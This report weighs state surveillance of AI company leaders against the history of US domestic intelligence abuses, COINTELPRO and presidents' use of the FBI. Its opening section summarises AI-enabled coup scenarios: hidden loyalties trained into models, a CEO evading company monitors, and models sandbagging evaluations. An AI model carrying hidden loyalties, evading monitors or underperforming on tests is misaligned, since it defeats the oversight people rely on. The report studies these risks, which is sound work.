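# Domestic intelligence abuses and the risks of state surveillance of AI company leaders

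## The proposal to watch AI company leaders, and the fear behind it

Domestic intelligence is the secret collection of information about people inside a country for purposes other than prosecuting a particular crime. Governments use it to find spies, terrorists and plotters, but they have also used it on critics and rivals. The standard American example is COINTELPRO, a set of covert FBI programmes that targeted domestic political groups from 1956 to 1971. In recent years some researchers have begun to worry that the head of a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, could use those systems to take over a state. It may seem prudent for the state to monitor such people, but in the United States the intelligence agencies answer to the president, who could also seize power unlawfully.

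In this report, "the executive" means the president or head of government and the agencies under that person's command, not a company's management. "Company leaders" means the chief executives, founders, directors and senior researchers of AI companies. An "executive takeover" is a seizure of unlawful power by a leader already in office, and is called a "self-coup" if it happens suddenly.

### How a few people might take over a state

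The fullest version of the worry is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out decrees, and a workforce to keep turning up. Any of these groups can refuse. Coups are so rare in mature democracies in large part because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make their consent unnecessary.

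The most direct method is to replace those people with AI systems that obey one person. Forethought does not expect this by default, since anything an army or a ministry deploys will draw scrutiny. But a head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military systems obey him. In a war scare, few people will want to delay deployment while lawyers settle what a robot should do when the commander-in-chief's orders conflict with the law. A plotter would not need the whole army either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out of it.

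In a second method, a chief executive could order the AI systems that already do his company's research to train the next generation to serve him covertly. Each generation would train its successor the same way until systems with a hidden loyalty ended up in the military. The three authors concede that in April 2025 this would have taken a great deal of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. But they argue that automating the research would remove those colleagues. Outside auditors might also miss the hidden loyalty if the company's own AI was well ahead of theirs.

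Exclusive access to the best models makes both methods easier. As costs rise, fewer companies can afford to stay at the frontier, and automation reduces the number of people inside each company who need the best models. Chief executives could demand unmonitored use for productivity, and officials could demand it for national security. Anyone with such access could use the models to do the work of an enormous staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers on a private project.

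Forethought names heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI projects, as likely plotters, so its argument is not specifically about technology billionaires. Of the five seizures of power it sketches, only one is led by a private company's chief executive, who builds an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up his firm. The appointed head of a government AI project leads another, and a group of officers leads a third. In the other two, a president or head of state uses AI against his own legislature. All five require AI far more advanced than what existed when Forethought wrote, though it noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

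AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells the company version at length. (The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.) In the story, the head of a fictional company fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a model that refuses no request and keeps no log, and he asks it whether he could plant a hidden loyalty in the company's other systems. Automated monitors, which the company set up mainly to catch spies and hackers, stand in his way. So he announces a confidential investigation into insider threats and gets a few compliant employees to hand over the access he lacks. By the time the White House imposes a committee to oversee the company's systems, they already work for him.

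Guesses within the small team range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming humanity avoids a takeover by the AI systems themselves. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. The team admits some tension between these two assumptions. The scenario also requires a company well ahead of its rivals and a chief executive who wants to rule, though the team adds that the plotter could just as well be a head of state.

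A later paper by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too strong and has the means to stop it. The estimates combine intuition with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, so their ordering probably deserves more attention than the percentages.

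### From checking the machines to watching the people

These writers mostly propose measures other than surveillance. Forethought recommends rules against AI help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and oversight by several public bodies at once. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party verifying both. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies share the capabilities and safety measures of their internal systems with selected government agencies. AI Futures Project comes closest to calling for watching people. It wants "tamper-proof oversight of all employees" at the leading companies before AI becomes capable of concealing its goals.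 In context, this seems to mean monitoring what staff do on company systems, but the group does not say who should hold the records.

The idea of watching AI company leaders comes from an analogy with coup-proofing, the measures a government takes to make its own violent or unlawful overthrow harder. Rulers who fear their generals have set up rival armed units, promoted loyalists and sent secret services to report on the officers. If a company leader could do what once required a general, the same reasoning would support having a secret service watch company leaders. Forethought uses the word "coup-proof" differently, to describe a single national AI project, should a government create one, in which no individual should have too much say.

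Some of the language of regime protection has already entered the American policy debate. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with a call to protect the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI or a "rival authority". The institute's remedies concern AI systems and markets, but a president could stretch "rival authority" to cover a company leader who merely opposed him.

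### Four degrees of state attention

The lightest form of attention is incident reporting, in which the company tells the government what went wrong. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. The state learns only what the company notices and chooses to pass on. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI agents also reached websites of the Commerce Department and the securities regulator in mid-2026 without the company noticing. He adds that the voluntary accord AI executives signed at the White House in September names no public authority to receive reports.

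System oversight goes further, with the state inspecting a company's models, computing use and internal controls, but not the private lives of its people. In the United States, developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that an executive order gives parts of the government privileged access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026), an article on an investors' site, reports Dean Ball's warning that putting AI oversight inside intelligence agencies threatens civil liberties. Ball had just joined OpenAI and was hardly neutral, but his argument does not depend on his employer.

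Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop spying or sabotage, normally by foreign states, and it treats company leaders as possible victims. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that the White House's AI chief cited the case without calling it state-sponsored. ExecutiveGov's *FBI-Led Team Protects Quantum Research From Spies, Hackers* describes a more established arrangement for quantum computing researchers, in which an FBI-led team with members from the CIA and the NSA helps each organisation find its weak points and draws up a tailored plan. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to recruit from the intelligence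 services.

Personal surveillance means monitoring a person's communications, movements, contacts or finances. In a hypothetical case, an FBI unit keeps a standing file on the head of a leading AI company because of what he might one day be able to do. The file contains his call records, his travel, his large payments and the names of the generals and senators he dines with.

Four institutions would matter most to the proposal. The FBI investigates federal crimes and also leads counterintelligence inside the country, so the agency that protects a company leader can also arrest him. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and has no police powers at home. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence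 adviser, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The present director, Jay Clayton, also runs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force.

### How one degree leads to another

A government that starts with incident reports and takes the coup argument seriously has a problem, because the reports come from the companies it is worried about. Forethought points out that American companies had no duty in 2025 to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a model with a hidden loyalty could underperform on tests if the person it served told it to. Such a government will want to inspect the systems itself.

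Inspecting AI systems means reading what people typed into them. Forethought wants companies to log internal AI use and review it with each user's role and duties in mind. It also wants AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. These requests are sensible given the threat, but in the AI Futures story the whole conspiracy is a conversation between a chief executive and the model he already consults about company policy. A log that exposed the plot would also contain his business plans, his complaints about the government, and perhaps his private troubles. An inspector can check a reactor without learning what its operator thinks of the president, but it is much harder to check an AI assistant without learning such things about its user. It therefore matters a great deal whether an independent auditor or an agency under the executive branch holds the log.

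Counterintelligence is another route to surveillance of people at AI companies. To protect a researcher from foreign recruiters, an officer needs to know whom she meets, what she owes and where her relatives live. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for such attention, warning that the Chinese Communist Party exploits people with family, financial and other ties to mainland China, including American citizens. Mint reports that Humans First, an advocacy group, now describes foreign nationals at AI companies as a security concern. Stix and colleagues suggest that access to the most advanced internal systems might depend on a security clearance, which in the United States involves a background investigation into a person's finances and foreign contacts. Once an agency has such a file on a researcher, it can use the file to investigate what she is planning rather than who wants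 to recruit her, without collecting anything new.

Timing is also a problem. An agency normally needs a predicate, meaning facts that justify opening an investigation, and a coup of this kind would produce few of them in advance. Company leaders already raise money, buy chips and lobby, and Forethought itself says that some misuse of AI for a coup would be continuous with legal activities such as lobbying. An agency that waits for evidence may act too late, but to start earlier it would have to watch everyone who runs such a company for as long as they run it, and most of what it collected would be lawful business and political activity.

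None of this makes the slide inevitable. According to its public description, the quantum team works with organisations on their own security, and a legislature could give oversight of AI systems to a body with no interest in people's private lives. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* judges American intelligence agencies unlikely to act at home, given their history of breaking laws. The essay disclaims any expertise in government, and the same agencies already screen models, which counts somewhat against its guess. It also imagines a softer approach, in which two men visit each leading lab and say unofficially that their bosses would like to follow its progress. This is plausible, and in one respect worse than a formal programme, because an informal visit need not leave an order for a court or legislature to examine.

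### The question, and the evidence that bears on it

Watching company leaders might reduce one route to unlawful power while opening another. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling CBS in September 2026 that he feared a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". He is an interested party, since he would be among those watched, but Forethought's list of plotters has the same implication.

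There are two reasons to doubt the proposal even before considering the history of intelligence abuses. First, wiretaps and informants work on plots that need accomplices, and AI matters here because it might make accomplices unnecessary. AI Futures Project notes that a chief executive might still bring in a few loyal staff, in which case traditional surveillance could pick up their conversations. Second, one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates is a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Agencies that report to that head of government would offer no protection against such an alliance, and their files on rival companies' leaders would help it.

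Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Archives and case histories show what American agencies did with their files on political figures, business leaders and scientists. Legal audits show how often agencies broke the limits that followed, and current events show how the executive already treats AI companies and their critics. Surveys and experiments measure the chilling effect, which is the lawful speech and conduct that people give up for fear of being watched. Studies across many countries test whether coup-proofing works and how else it affects a state. All of this is evidence by analogy, because no public study of a programme to watch AI company leaders has come to light. One may exist, but the field is tiny. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, counts only a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power.

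## The Church Committee's record of COINTELPRO and related programmes

The best evidence of how American domestic intelligence worked in practice comes from the Church Committee. The Senate set up this eleven-member committee in January 1975, after allegations of serious wrongdoing by the intelligence agencies, under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. In April 1976 the committee published its findings on domestic intelligence as *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*. It issued the detailed evidence in a companion volume of thirteen staff studies, *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*.

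### How the committee worked

The Church Committee looked at programmes from every administration since Franklin Roosevelt's. It questioned about 800 witnesses, roughly 250 of them under oath in closed session and 50 in public. It had subpoena power and obtained some 110,000 pages of documents from the agencies, the White House and presidential libraries. *COINTELPRO* (1976), the staff study of the FBI's covert programmes, drew on more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents, depositions from many of the agents involved and interviews with several targets.

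This record is stronger evidence than a memoir or a press report because FBI officials wrote most of the documents at the time and did not expect outsiders to read them. An agent who wanted to send an anonymous letter had to tell headquarters whom he hoped to harm and how, so the files contain plain statements of motive that few officials would make afterwards. The committee's staff could also check testimony against the files. Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, swore that he had briefed Attorney General Ramsey Clark about COINTELPRO, and Clark denied it. DeLoach habitually wrote a memo after such conversations, but the FBI could not produce one about this briefing.

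An earlier inquiry shows how much access to the documents mattered. In 1974 the Justice Department set up a review under Henry Petersen, an assistant attorney general. His lawyers worked from FBI summaries that omitted the targets' names and affiliations, and they could check only a sample for accuracy. They concluded that the interference with free speech had been "insubstantial" and that the department should not open a criminal investigation. The Church Committee staff objected that Petersen's team had reached this result partly by dividing the actions into small categories. If poison-pen letters to spouses made up 1% of the total, the review treated them as minor, regardless of how much they damaged the marriages.

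The National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* documents how the White House and the CIA tried to limit what the senators could see. The Church Committee complained of delays but judged the agencies' cooperation generally good. It also concluded that briefings from senior officials did not adequately describe what their agencies were doing, and that nobody could oversee the agencies without regular access to their working documents.

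### From the Communist Party to the campus

The FBI began COINTELPRO in August 1956 against the American Communist Party. It had some reason for concern, since it had evidence that the party had been involved in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. But the Supreme Court was making it harder to prosecute party members, and earlier trials had exposed more than 100 informants. So officials used methods against the party that they had previously used against foreign spies. Informants worsened the party's quarrel over Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin, and the FBI gave the tax authorities the names of underground members.

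In March 1960 FBI headquarters told field offices to step up efforts against communist infiltration of organisations ranging from the NAACP, a leading civil rights group, to a local scout troop. According to the Church Committee staff, this began the FBI's shift from targeting Communist Party members to targeting people supposedly under communist influence, and then people who merely took positions that communists also supported, such as school integration.

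Four more programmes followed. In 1961 the FBI opened one against the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist group, although it had no evidence that the group engaged in espionage. The head of the COINTELPRO unit explained that the Bureau did not discriminate between subversive organisations. In 1964, after the murder of civil rights workers, the FBI started a programme against the Ku Klux Klan and similar "White Hate" groups. In 1967, after a summer of riots, it opened one against "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups", and the first list of targets included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the nonviolent organisation led by Martin Luther King Jr. The last programme, in 1968, targeted the "New Left", which the programme's supervisor could define only as "more or less an attitude". Under this programme, the FBI targeted two students because they had defended the use of a four-letter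 word.

Field offices proposed 3,247 actions over the fifteen years, and headquarters approved 2,370, or about 73%. The Communist Party programme accounted for 1,388 of the approved actions, or about 59%, although the committee's staff described the later programmes as generally less restrained.

### From proposal to action

An action usually began when a field agent wrote to headquarters describing the target, the method and the hoped-for result. A supervisor at headquarters reviewed the proposal and sent it up through his section chief. Officials below the level of assistant director rarely approved proposals, and one of the top three men in the Bureau often made the decision. The order establishing each programme warned field offices not to act without headquarters' permission.

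The FBI's strict system of internal approval failed because reviewers focused on whether an action would work and whether anyone could trace it to the FBI. The New Left supervisor said that before approving an anonymous letter to a spouse, he would want to know how a separation would disrupt the movement. When George Moore, who ran the section responsible for the Klan and Black Nationalist programmes, was asked whether anyone had discussed their constitutionality, he replied, "No, we never gave it a thought." The FBI's inspectors checked whether offices were running the programmes efficiently, and the official in charge of the inspectors testified that he had no instructions to look for constitutional violations.

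About 28% of the approved actions aimed to turn members of a group against one another or to divide groups that might have become allies. A similar share were propaganda, much of it trivial, such as mailing magazine articles anonymously. Agents also used the "snitch jacket", spreading the false story that a group member was a police informant, even inside groups known to have murdered informers. They told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers had ordered his killing, hoping he would retaliate. They sent one activist's husband a letter supporting his suspicion that she was unfaithful, although the FBI's informants did not know this to be true. The couple separated, and the field office reported this as a "tangible result". Field offices also claimed at least four assaults as results.

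Roughly 18% of the approved actions directly targeted speaking, teaching, writing or meeting. The FBI tried to get teachers dismissed and newspapers evicted. It arranged a tax audit of one professor to distract him from politics. Before the 1968 Democratic convention, its Chicago office filled in 217 housing forms with invented addresses, and demonstrators searched the city for housing that did not exist.

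### How COINTELPRO ended

The FBI had told some people outside the Bureau a little about COINTELPRO. Hoover wrote to President Eisenhower's special assistant and to the attorney general in 1958 about a programme to promote "disruption" in the Communist Party, and his briefing papers for a House subcommittee described some of the techniques. None of these documents mentioned the techniques that risked serious harm to the targets. The Church Committee staff found no sign that any recipient asked to know more. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and another said that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped it.

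On 8 March 1971 burglars broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and the documents they took soon reached the press. Some carried the unfamiliar caption "COINTELPRO". Fearing exposure, headquarters closed all the programmes on 27 April "for security reasons", but its order left open the possibility of similar actions in exceptional cases. When the committee later asked about such actions, the FBI first replied that it had found none, then located two. The committee's staff discovered a third.

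### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI opened a security investigation of King's organisation in 1962. It suspected he was taking advice from two communist associates, according to a congressional report among the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. A counterintelligence agency could reasonably ask whether a foreign power was reaching a national leader through his advisers. But the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division at first judged communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure". The Church Committee found that the facts did not change significantly after this, yet Hoover later told Congress that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important".

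After King's "I have a dream" speech in August 1963, the same division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". By late December, officials were planning a campaign to discredit him. Within days of *Time* magazine naming him Man of the Year, they decided to "take him off his pedestal" and to choose and promote a replacement. The FBI had begun by worrying that others were influencing King, but it now objected to his own influence.

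FBI agents tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s telephones and hid microphones in his hotel rooms. They used what they gathered to discredit him with officials, members of Congress, foreign heads of state, churches, universities and the press. The Bureau needed no new law or court's permission to do this. *The FBI's Vendetta* explains that the Bureau relied on a vague authority to investigate "subversives" and an equally vague one to wiretap without a warrant. Attorney General Robert Kennedy received material from a wiretap on King, some of it political.

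On 21 November 1964 the FBI mailed King a tape made from the hotel recordings, with an unsigned letter. The historian David Garrow's *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr* quotes the letter. The writer called King a fraud, told him there was only one thing left for him to do, and gave him 34 days to do it before the nation learned what he was. King and his advisers took this as a demand that he kill himself. One agent testified that the tape was meant to destroy King's marriage. According to Garrow (2019), files released much later show that Hoover himself authorised the mailing.

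King met Hoover ten days after the mailing, but the FBI continued its campaign until King's death in 1968 and kept attacking his reputation afterwards. In early 1968 headquarters told field offices that he could become a "messiah" for black nationalists if he gave up nonviolence, which he had not done. The Church Committee concluded that the FBI had set out to destroy a nonviolent man "as insurance against his abandoning non-violence".

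Historians still argue about Hoover's motives. The New York Review of Books cites his rage at King's criticism of the FBI and his displeasure at the success of nonviolent protest, and suggests that no one explanation is probably enough. For the question of surveillance, his motives matter less than the fact that a security investigation gave him the recordings.

The King case also shows that the COINTELPRO totals are too low, because the FBI classified much of what it did to King as investigation, including acts that the Church Committee staff said nobody could honestly describe that way. Some of the harm cannot be undone. The FBI's files contain damaging claims about King's private life that outsiders cannot check against the recordings, which remain under court seal.

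### Mail, telegrams and Army files

The FBI was not alone. The Church Committee gave these figures for collection by several agencies:

| Programme | Agency | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail opening | CIA | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters opened and photographed; an index of almost 1.5 million names |
| Mail opening | FBI | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters in eight cities |
| Operation CHAOS | CIA | 1967–1973 | About 300,000 people indexed; files on some 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups |
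| SHAMROCK | NSA | 1947–1975 | Millions of private telegrams |
| Files on civilians | Army | Mid-1960s–1971 | An estimated 100,000 Americans |

The CIA knew that the mail-opening programmes were illegal. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a paper for President Nixon which correctly described mail opening as illegal, falsely claimed that it had stopped, and proposed resuming it. Nixon agreed, then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening mail. Its officials worried about the "flap potential", meaning the trouble it would face if the public found out.

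CHAOS was a CIA programme to find foreign direction behind American protest. The law that created the CIA denied it internal security functions, but looking for foreign influence on domestic groups soon leads to keeping files on them. The Army began keeping files because it feared riots. Its agents collected anything that related "even remotely" to people active in places where disorder might break out. This led them to attend a priests' conference on birth control and a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington, where they thought a local dissident might be present.

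Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of messages that their customers believed to be private. The NSA also kept watch lists of names supplied by other agencies, including the names of Americans involved in protest, and searched its intercepted communications for them in a programme that became known as MINARET. No statute set out the NSA's powers and limits, and the Church Committee found the same gap in the FBI's domestic intelligence work. SHAMROCK lasted 28 years, which shows how long a company can keep complying with a secret request once it has agreed to it. This history is relevant to AI companies' promises to resist improper requests.

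### Why the programmes grew

The committee found that officials across the agencies started with a limited aim, such as catching spies or preventing violence, and ended up collecting information on lawful political activity.

The vague label for the threat contributed to the abuses. Attorney General Robert Jackson had warned as early as 1940 that "subversive" had no definite meaning, unlike "murder" or "larceny". Someone could therefore remain under suspicion despite a lack of evidence. When a field office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters ordered it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-communist either.

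The FBI also investigated people for what they might do, and did not need a committed or planned crime as grounds. Moore credited Elijah Muhammad, who led the Nation of Islam, with keeping his followers off the streets during the riots of 1967 and 1968. He still defended targeting the group, arguing that its discipline gave it the "potential" for violence. The case for watching AI company leaders also rests on what they might do.

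A prosecutor eventually has to charge someone or drop the case, but an investigation without a suspected crime has no natural end. The FBI investigated the NAACP for more than 25 years for communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that the organisation tended to steer clear of communists. The FBI also watched the Socialist Workers Party for over three decades while admitting that the party had committed no crimes.

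FBI headquarters also rewarded activity, so an agent had little to gain by reporting that his target was harmless. Field offices usually had to report results every 90 days, and headquarters told them to give themselves the benefit of the doubt about whether an action had caused an outcome. Offices with good results often received letters of commendation or cash awards. Offices working against the Black Panthers had to submit new proposals every two weeks. When agents did not gather enough material on the morals of the New Left, headquarters reprimanded every office and asked for more.

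Collecting information also tempted agents to misuse it. The Church Committee staff observed that intensive investigation inevitably uncovered a group's personal and organisational weaknesses, and that agents used them. Tom Charles Huston, a Nixon aide who had tried in 1970 to expand illegal domestic spying, later told the senators that officials would move from targeting "the kid with a bomb" to targeting one with a picket sign, and then one with the wrong candidate's bumper sticker.

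The programme against the Klan shows that such growth was avoidable. With few exceptions, it kept to its original list of 26 organisations and did not spread to lawful right-wing groups. The FBI attributed this to excellent informants. It probably also helped that the Klan was an identifiable organisation whose members were committing serious crimes. Yet even against this narrow target, the FBI used unlawful methods. Agents sent a Klan leader's wife an anonymous letter about his adultery, and they gave judges hearing another Klansman's appeal press reports of his speech at a rally.

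### What the surveillance achieved

The Church Committee accepted that focused FBI investigations could catch foreign agents and prevent serious violence, and it examined cases in which the FBI had done so. FBI witnesses considered the Klan programme one of their most effective, though the unit chief acknowledged that it might have succeeded without covert disruption. None of those questioned thought the New Left programme had generally worked.

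The FBI's search for people who might overthrow the government is the closest match to the proposed surveillance of AI company leaders. Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of "subversives" on that basis. Prosecutors had not charged any person or group since 1957 under the main laws against planning or advocating such an overthrow. The lack of charges does not prove that the investigations were useless, since the courts had made those laws hard to enforce and a plot can collapse without a trial. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that 1.3% led to a conviction and that only about 2% gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. An agency looking for a rare plotter among a few dozen company leaders might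 have better chances because the group is much smaller, but it would have no past cases from which to learn what such a plot looks like.

### Gaps and objections

The senators saw what agencies had written down, kept and handed over. FBI officials claimed to have briefed presidents and attorneys general in person, but had no notes to prove it. A search of the field offices' COINTELPRO files found five operations that the Justice Department's review had missed, and the staff thought that searching the FBI's 500,000 other case files might reveal more. The totals are therefore a minimum in these respects. The reported effects could be overstated or understated, because offices were encouraged to claim credit but reported results for only 22% of approved actions, and much of the harm may never have been recorded.

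The committee also chose to investigate suspected wrongdoing, so its cases are not a fair sample of intelligence work. It acknowledged this and noted that the agencies performed vital tasks elsewhere. Its findings can show that serious abuse happened repeatedly, and how, but not how often ordinary investigations went wrong. The period was also unusual. Fear of Soviet communism was strong, there were riots and bombings, and Congress and the public pressed the FBI to act. Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director during the inquiry, argued that his predecessors had done what presidents, Congress and the people expected of them. There is a good deal of truth in this, but it is little comfort, because a government frightened of an AI-enabled coup would put similar pressure on its agencies.

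Two Republican members, Barry Goldwater and the committee's vice chairman, John Tower, declined to sign the final report. They objected mainly to the proposed restrictions, which they thought would weaken agencies that the country needed. This is a serious argument about how tightly Congress should have bound the agencies afterwards, but not about the accuracy of the memos or the counts. In his covering letter, Church wrote that the whole committee, including Tower, believed the abuses were not the work of any single party, administration or man.

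COINTELPRO differs most from the present proposal in whom it targeted. Most of its targets were students, teachers, small parties and protest groups, who had little money and did not know who was behind their misfortunes. The head of a frontier AI company has lawyers, lobbyists and ready access to the press. In at least one case the FBI sided with business. Clergymen and university teachers bought shares in a large corporation to protest at its annual meeting against its war production, and agents passed their plans to a contact in the company's management.

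Prominence did not reliably protect people from the intelligence agencies. The FBI targeted Martin Luther King Jr. partly because he was so famous. The Army kept files on a senator and a congressman because they had attended peaceful political meetings. The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had permitted or encouraged agencies to supply it with political intelligence.

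## Presidents who used intelligence agencies against rivals and critics

Presidents of both parties used the FBI to learn about their opponents long before Watergate. The main evidence is *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, a chapter of the Church Committee's 1976 report. The chapter covers White House requests and material the FBI volunteered. J. Edgar Hoover directed the FBI under all six presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, so most of the requests went to him.

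Many of these requests were name checks, where the White House asked for whatever the FBI's files held on a named person. The FBI did no new investigation for these checks, so a rumour that an agent had written down decades earlier could reach the president unverified. Thomas Bishop, the official responsible for answering the requests, testified that the Bureau sent everything it had. He said "Who am I to ask the President of the United States" to explain why he did not question the president's legal basis for wanting the information.

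### Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower

In May and June 1940, Roosevelt's secretary, Stephen Early, wrote to Hoover about people who had sent the White House critical telegrams. Roosevelt wanted the FBI to file their names, and it did. The Church Committee reported no further use of the names, but anyone who later requested a name check on one of them could have learned of the telegram.

Under Harry Truman, the FBI wiretapped a former Roosevelt aide for almost three years. Attorney General Tom Clark authorised the tap in 1945, and told Hoover that Truman was "particularly concerned" about the man's activities and did not want them to interfere with the administration of government. Hoover did not record what those activities were. Truman's military aide, Harry Vaughan, received more than 175 reports, according to the Church Committee. In 1947 Hoover told Vaughan that a former Roosevelt aide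 was trying to influence Truman's appointments. If this was the same man, the tap probably had more to do with office politics than national security.

In January 1956 Hoover warned Dwight Eisenhower's staff that racial tension in the South might turn violent, and a presidential aide suggested that he brief the Cabinet. The FBI then sent the White House inside information on the NAACP's lobbying, including which senators its delegations planned to visit and what happened at some of the meetings. When Hoover gave his briefing in March, he went beyond the threat of violence and reported on the NAACP's plans in Congress and the political activities of southern governors and senators.

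### Robert Kennedy and the sugar lobby

In February 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy asked the FBI what was behind a foreign country's pressure on Congress over sugar quotas, which set how much sugar each country could sell in the United States. He reasoned that the administration would have to act if the country's representatives were giving out money or gifts. This was a reasonable concern for a counterintelligence agency.

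The FBI tapped the home telephones of three Agriculture Department officials and the clerk of the House Agriculture Committee, and the home and office telephones of a lobbyist registered as the country's agent. It also hid a microphone in a New York hotel room where the committee's chairman met foreign officials. When Congress returned to sugar quotas in 1962, agents tapped the clerk again, along with a lawyer's office telephone.

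The FBI found signs of possibly unlawful influence but no payments. It also learned which members of the House committee were undecided, and heard a lobbyist claim that he had the Republican senators "all lined up". In a 1966 assessment quoted by the Church Committee, the FBI concluded that the taps had "contributed heavily to the Administration's success" in passing its legislation. Kennedy had ended the first round of taps in April 1961, saying they were no longer justified because the bill had passed. His explanation suggests that bribery was not his only concern, since the bill's passage would hardly have settled whether anyone had been bribed.

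### Johnson's convention squad and name checks

Lyndon Johnson's main difficulty at the August 1964 Democratic convention in Atlantic City was a dispute over who would represent Mississippi. The Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, a civil rights group, wanted its delegates seated instead of the state's regular delegation. Johnson's aide Walter Jenkins asked the FBI to send a special squad. Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison with the White House, took about 30 agents to Atlantic City, officially to help protect the president and watch for disorder.

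The squad tapped Martin Luther King's hotel room, hid a microphone in the headquarters of another civil rights group, and had agents pose as reporters. The White House learned which governors the challengers hoped would lobby Johnson, which states' votes they needed, and which compromise they would privately accept. Jenkins and DeLoach later denied that the squad had a political purpose, and Jenkins did not believe the White House had used the political material. But the Church Committee found an unsigned White House memo in Johnson's presidential library that disclosed King's strategy for a meeting Johnson was due to attend, suggesting at least one political use.

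In October 1964 another aide, Bill Moyers, asked the FBI for name checks on everyone in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent. According to Time, the FBI checked 15 people and found a traffic violation and a love affair.

As opposition to the Vietnam War grew, Johnson's staff asked the FBI for checks on people who had sent protest telegrams, on several well-known journalists and on seven senators who had criticised the bombing of North Vietnam. In its memo on the senators, the FBI noted that George McGovern had spoken at a rally sponsored by a pacifist group. The White House also requested reports on people who had written books disputing the official account of President Kennedy's assassination, and some of the reports included damaging details about the writers' private lives. Marvin Watson, the aide behind many of the requests, told the FBI to address its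 replies to a more junior colleague so that nobody would suspect the president's interest.

### Nixon and the 17 wiretaps

From 1969 to 1971 the FBI tapped 14 executive branch officials and three journalists for the Nixon White House, which said it was looking for the source of classified leaks. Most of the requests came from Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, or his deputy, Alexander Haig. For three of the taps, nobody recorded a national security reason. Two of these were on domestic policy advisers with no access to foreign policy papers, and the third was on a speechwriter who had agreed to brief a reporter on a speech about welfare reform and federal money for the states. The FBI also kept listening to at least two people after they had left the government to advise Senator Edmund Muskie, then the leading Democratic prospect for the presidency.

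The taps produced a good deal of political news, such as how senators might vote and which newspaper was planning an article critical of Kissinger. The White House used some of it. When Hoover reported that Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary, was planning a magazine article against Nixon's Vietnam policy, one aide wrote that the White House could now "counteract this article in any number of ways". Another, John Ehrlichman, said they needed more early warnings of this kind. After May 1970 Hoover sent his summaries to H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's political adviser, instead of Kissinger, although the taps were part of an inquiry into foreign policy leaks.

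### The Huston Plan

Nixon's staff also believed that foreign powers were behind the student and antiwar protests. When the agencies found little evidence of this, the staff blamed weak intelligence. Hoover had cut back some of the FBI's methods in the mid-1960s and ordered an end to its break-ins in 1966, possibly because Senate hearings had turned the public against such practices. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence work, wanted these limits lifted and found an ally in Tom Charles Huston, the White House aide.

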